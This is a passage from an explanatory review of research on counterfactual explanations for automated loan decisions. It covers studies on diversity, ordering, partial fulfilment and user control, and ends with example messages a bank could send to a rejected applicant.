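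The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of diversity. It also measured only understanding and trust. Tompkins and colleagues point out that a varied set may still help people act, because a person might be unable to make any of the changes in a narrow set.

Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, found a clearer benefit from seeing several counterfactuals. In a laboratory study with 109 usable participants, one group saw a single counterfactual for a rejected loan application, and two groups saw a large set generated by DiCE. One of the two also had tools for sorting and comparing the options. On seven questions about the explanation, people with one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers, those with many but no tools averaged 5.14, and those with many and the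 tools averaged 5.0.

Bove asked participants to judge statements about the application they had just seen, such as whether a shorter loan would have changed the result, while Tompkins and colleagues asked participants to predict decisions about new people. Several counterfactuals may therefore help someone understand their own case but not how the model treats others.

Bove also found a common mistake among participants who saw several alternatives, fifteen of whom thought they could or should combine them. One concluded that the applicant should borrow less, find a new position and wait ten years, although these changes came from three separate counterfactuals. A bank that lists alternatives should therefore say that each one is enough on its own. The comparison tools may help people choose, since ten of those who had them picked out the most feasible options, compared with four of those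 who didn't.

### Putting the changes in order

When one change affects another, the result can depend on their order. The loan applicant would qualify with an income of $60,000 and no debt if she still had two years in her job. Suppose she has to change employers to earn that much. If she moves now and reapplies in two years, she will have two years in the new job and a score of 3 − 0 + 1 − 4 = 0. If she moves just before reapplying, she will not have those two years, and her score will be −1. An explanation that lists only the changes in income and debt omits this effect of timing.

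Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, search for the changes and their order together. They minimize

distance + γ × ordering cost,

where γ sets how much the order matters. The ordering cost adds up the changes that people still have to make themselves after the effects of earlier steps. In the paper's loan example, one extra point of job skill raises income by six points. The program recommends raising job skill by one and then income by six, but someone who completes the first step has already completed the second. The plan lists two attributes and requires one action.

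The method assumes that a later step can't undo an earlier one. In another example, longer working hours raise income but harm health, and the program recommends improving health first. It calculates that this order takes less effort because it leaves out any harm the longer hours do to health afterward. If that harm occurs, the person has to make up for it in either order.

Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, give people directions instead of a final target. Their method, StEP, divides the training data into groups of similar cases and calculates one direction toward the approved people in each group:

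direction = Σ α(distance to approved person) × (approved person − applicant)

The weight α is larger for people closer to the applicant. She chooses a direction, makes some progress and reapplies. If the bank rejects her again, it calculates new directions from her new figures.

This suits people who can't make one large change or who are unlikely to follow a plan exactly. But someone who sees only the next step doesn't know how many more will follow. The directions also aren't necessarily sparse, because they can include every attribute on which the applicant differs from approved people.

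### Reapplying after completing part of an edit

People may also reapply before making all the changes when the bank has given them a complete edit. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) describes three reasons: they may be unable to finish, hope that less will be enough, or read a bulleted list as a choice of options. If the bank rejects them again, it gives them a new explanation based on their new figures.

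Reapplying early saves effort when the target lies well past the decision boundary. If the bank recommends five more years in the job to allow a safety margin, an applicant who reapplies after four may get the loan a year sooner. Zhou proves that reapplying early can't increase total effort if the bank always gives the exact nearest counterfactual under distances such as L1. The target remains the nearest counterfactual as the person moves toward it, so they never have to switch to a different one.

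Many programs don't find the exact nearest counterfactual, and the target they recommend can change as a person works toward it. In one of Zhou's examples, a mortgage model approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt gets the higher target and moves halfway there, to $30,000 and $3,000. The program then recommends the lower target. Moving halfway again returns the applicant to the starting point, and the cycle can repeat forever.

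Zhou also simulated a program that chooses randomly among several targets, favoring nearer ones. With five targets, people who went only halfway to the chosen target each time needed ten times as much effort as those who completed one edit. Applicants can waste effort in the same way if a bank offers several alternatives and they keep switching between them.

Results on real data were less extreme. Zhou tested three search methods from DiCE's software on the Adult and German Credit datasets, with up to 30 applications per person. With two of the methods, going only 30 or 50 percent of the way to the target each time raised total effort by as much as 80 percent in some tests on the Adult data. On German Credit, the same two methods required less effort when people took smaller steps, probably because the original targets required larger changes than necessary.

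In the loan model, progress on different attributes adds up. If the applicant stayed two more years and then got a $20,000 raise, she would have completed half of each single-attribute alternative, and her score would be 0. Under the "either" rule described earlier, completing half of each would not help her, because with an income of $45,000 and a debt of $7,500 she would meet neither condition.

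A new explanation can still lead her away from a good plan. Suppose she is working on the joint edit and reapplies after one year, having repaid $2,500 but not yet received a raise. Her score is −1.25. If the bank looks for the nearest L1 edit, it will tell her to stay another two and a half years, although she could finish the original plan in one year. Zhou suggests letting applicants tell the bank about earlier applications so that its advice stays consistent. The bank could also warn them what may happen if they complete only part of an edit.

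### Letting the applicant steer the search

DiCE lets users choose which attributes may change and by how much. An applicant with a deadline needs this control because the bank doesn't know all her limits. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such control also helps people understand a model.

Sixty-four students had 30 minutes to work out how an unfamiliar model made its decisions. Its five attributes had only letters for names, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about loans or incomes. Everyone could generate new sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. The search settings stayed fixed for one group, and the computer changed them at random for another. The third group used sliders to make each attribute more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

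| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

People with control explored more than those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the model better and weren't significantly more satisfied. They were the most frustrated group and rated their own understanding lower than people with fixed settings did. Kölmel and colleagues think earlier studies may have found benefits because the interactive versions also gave people more information.

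All three groups did fairly well with this simple model, so they had limited room to improve. The students also had no personal reason to exclude an attribute, whereas the loan applicant may know that she can't get a raise. The study therefore gives little reason to add sliders to an explanation of a past decision, but it doesn't show whether control makes advice more useful. A bank could ask applicants a few plain questions about their limits and set up the search for them.

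### Messages for the loan applicant

The table shows what the bank could write to two applicants with the same figures. One wants to understand the rejection, and the other needs approval within two years and is subject to the two-year limits described earlier.

| Form | To understand the decision | To get approved within two years |
|---|---|---|
| One single-attribute edit | "We would have approved your application if you had spent six years in your current job instead of two, with the same income and debt. Other changes could also have been enough. Your debt counted against you too." | "No single change within the limits you gave us would be enough in two years. A combination of changes would be." |
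| Several alternatives | "We would have approved your application if you had earned $80,000 or spent six years in your job, with your other figures unchanged. Either would have been enough. Your debt also counted against you, but repaying it alone would not have been enough." | "No single change would be enough, but either of these combinations would be. You could stay in your job for two years and repay all $10,000 of your debt. Or you could stay for two years, repay $5,000 and raise your income to $50,000. Choose one and complete every part." |
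| One joint edit | "We would have approved your application with an income of $50,000, a debt of $5,000 and four years in your job. You would have needed all three. One year in your job counts as much as $10,000 of income or $5,000 of debt." | "You would qualify in two years if you stayed in your job, earned at least $50,000 and owed no more than $5,000. Meeting only one or two of these targets would not be enough." |
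| An ordered plan | "Your score was 2 points too low. Two more years in your job would have added 1 point, owing $5,000 less would have added 0.5, and earning $10,000 more would have added the last 0.5." | "Stay in your job and ask for a raise to $50,000 this year. Repay $2,500 in each of the next two years. For every $1,000 your income falls short of $50,000, repay another $500. Apply after two years, because the first year's steps alone would not be enough." |

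The messages differ because an explanation of the past decision can include changes that the applicant could not make in time, such as doubling her income. Messages that explain a past decision therefore need a warning that they are not advice.

The single-attribute message is true but almost useless to the applicant with a deadline. If the bank left out the message's second sentence, she might give up. Offering alternatives lets her choose the combination she finds easier, which the bank can't judge without knowing how much effort each change would take her. The plan also covers what to do if she doesn't get the full raise. She should ask for the raise early, because the answer determines how much debt she has to repay.

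Every message about qualifying in two years should also state how long the bank will honor the figures and that the targets leave no safety margin. The bank should present the joint edit as a bulleted list only if it says clearly that she has to complete every item.

The step-by-step account of the score works well for this model because each change adds the same number of points in any order. Under the "both" rule, whichever change came first would appear to do nothing, and the second would appear to do everything. In that case, the bank should explain that the changes work only together and not attribute part of the result to each one.
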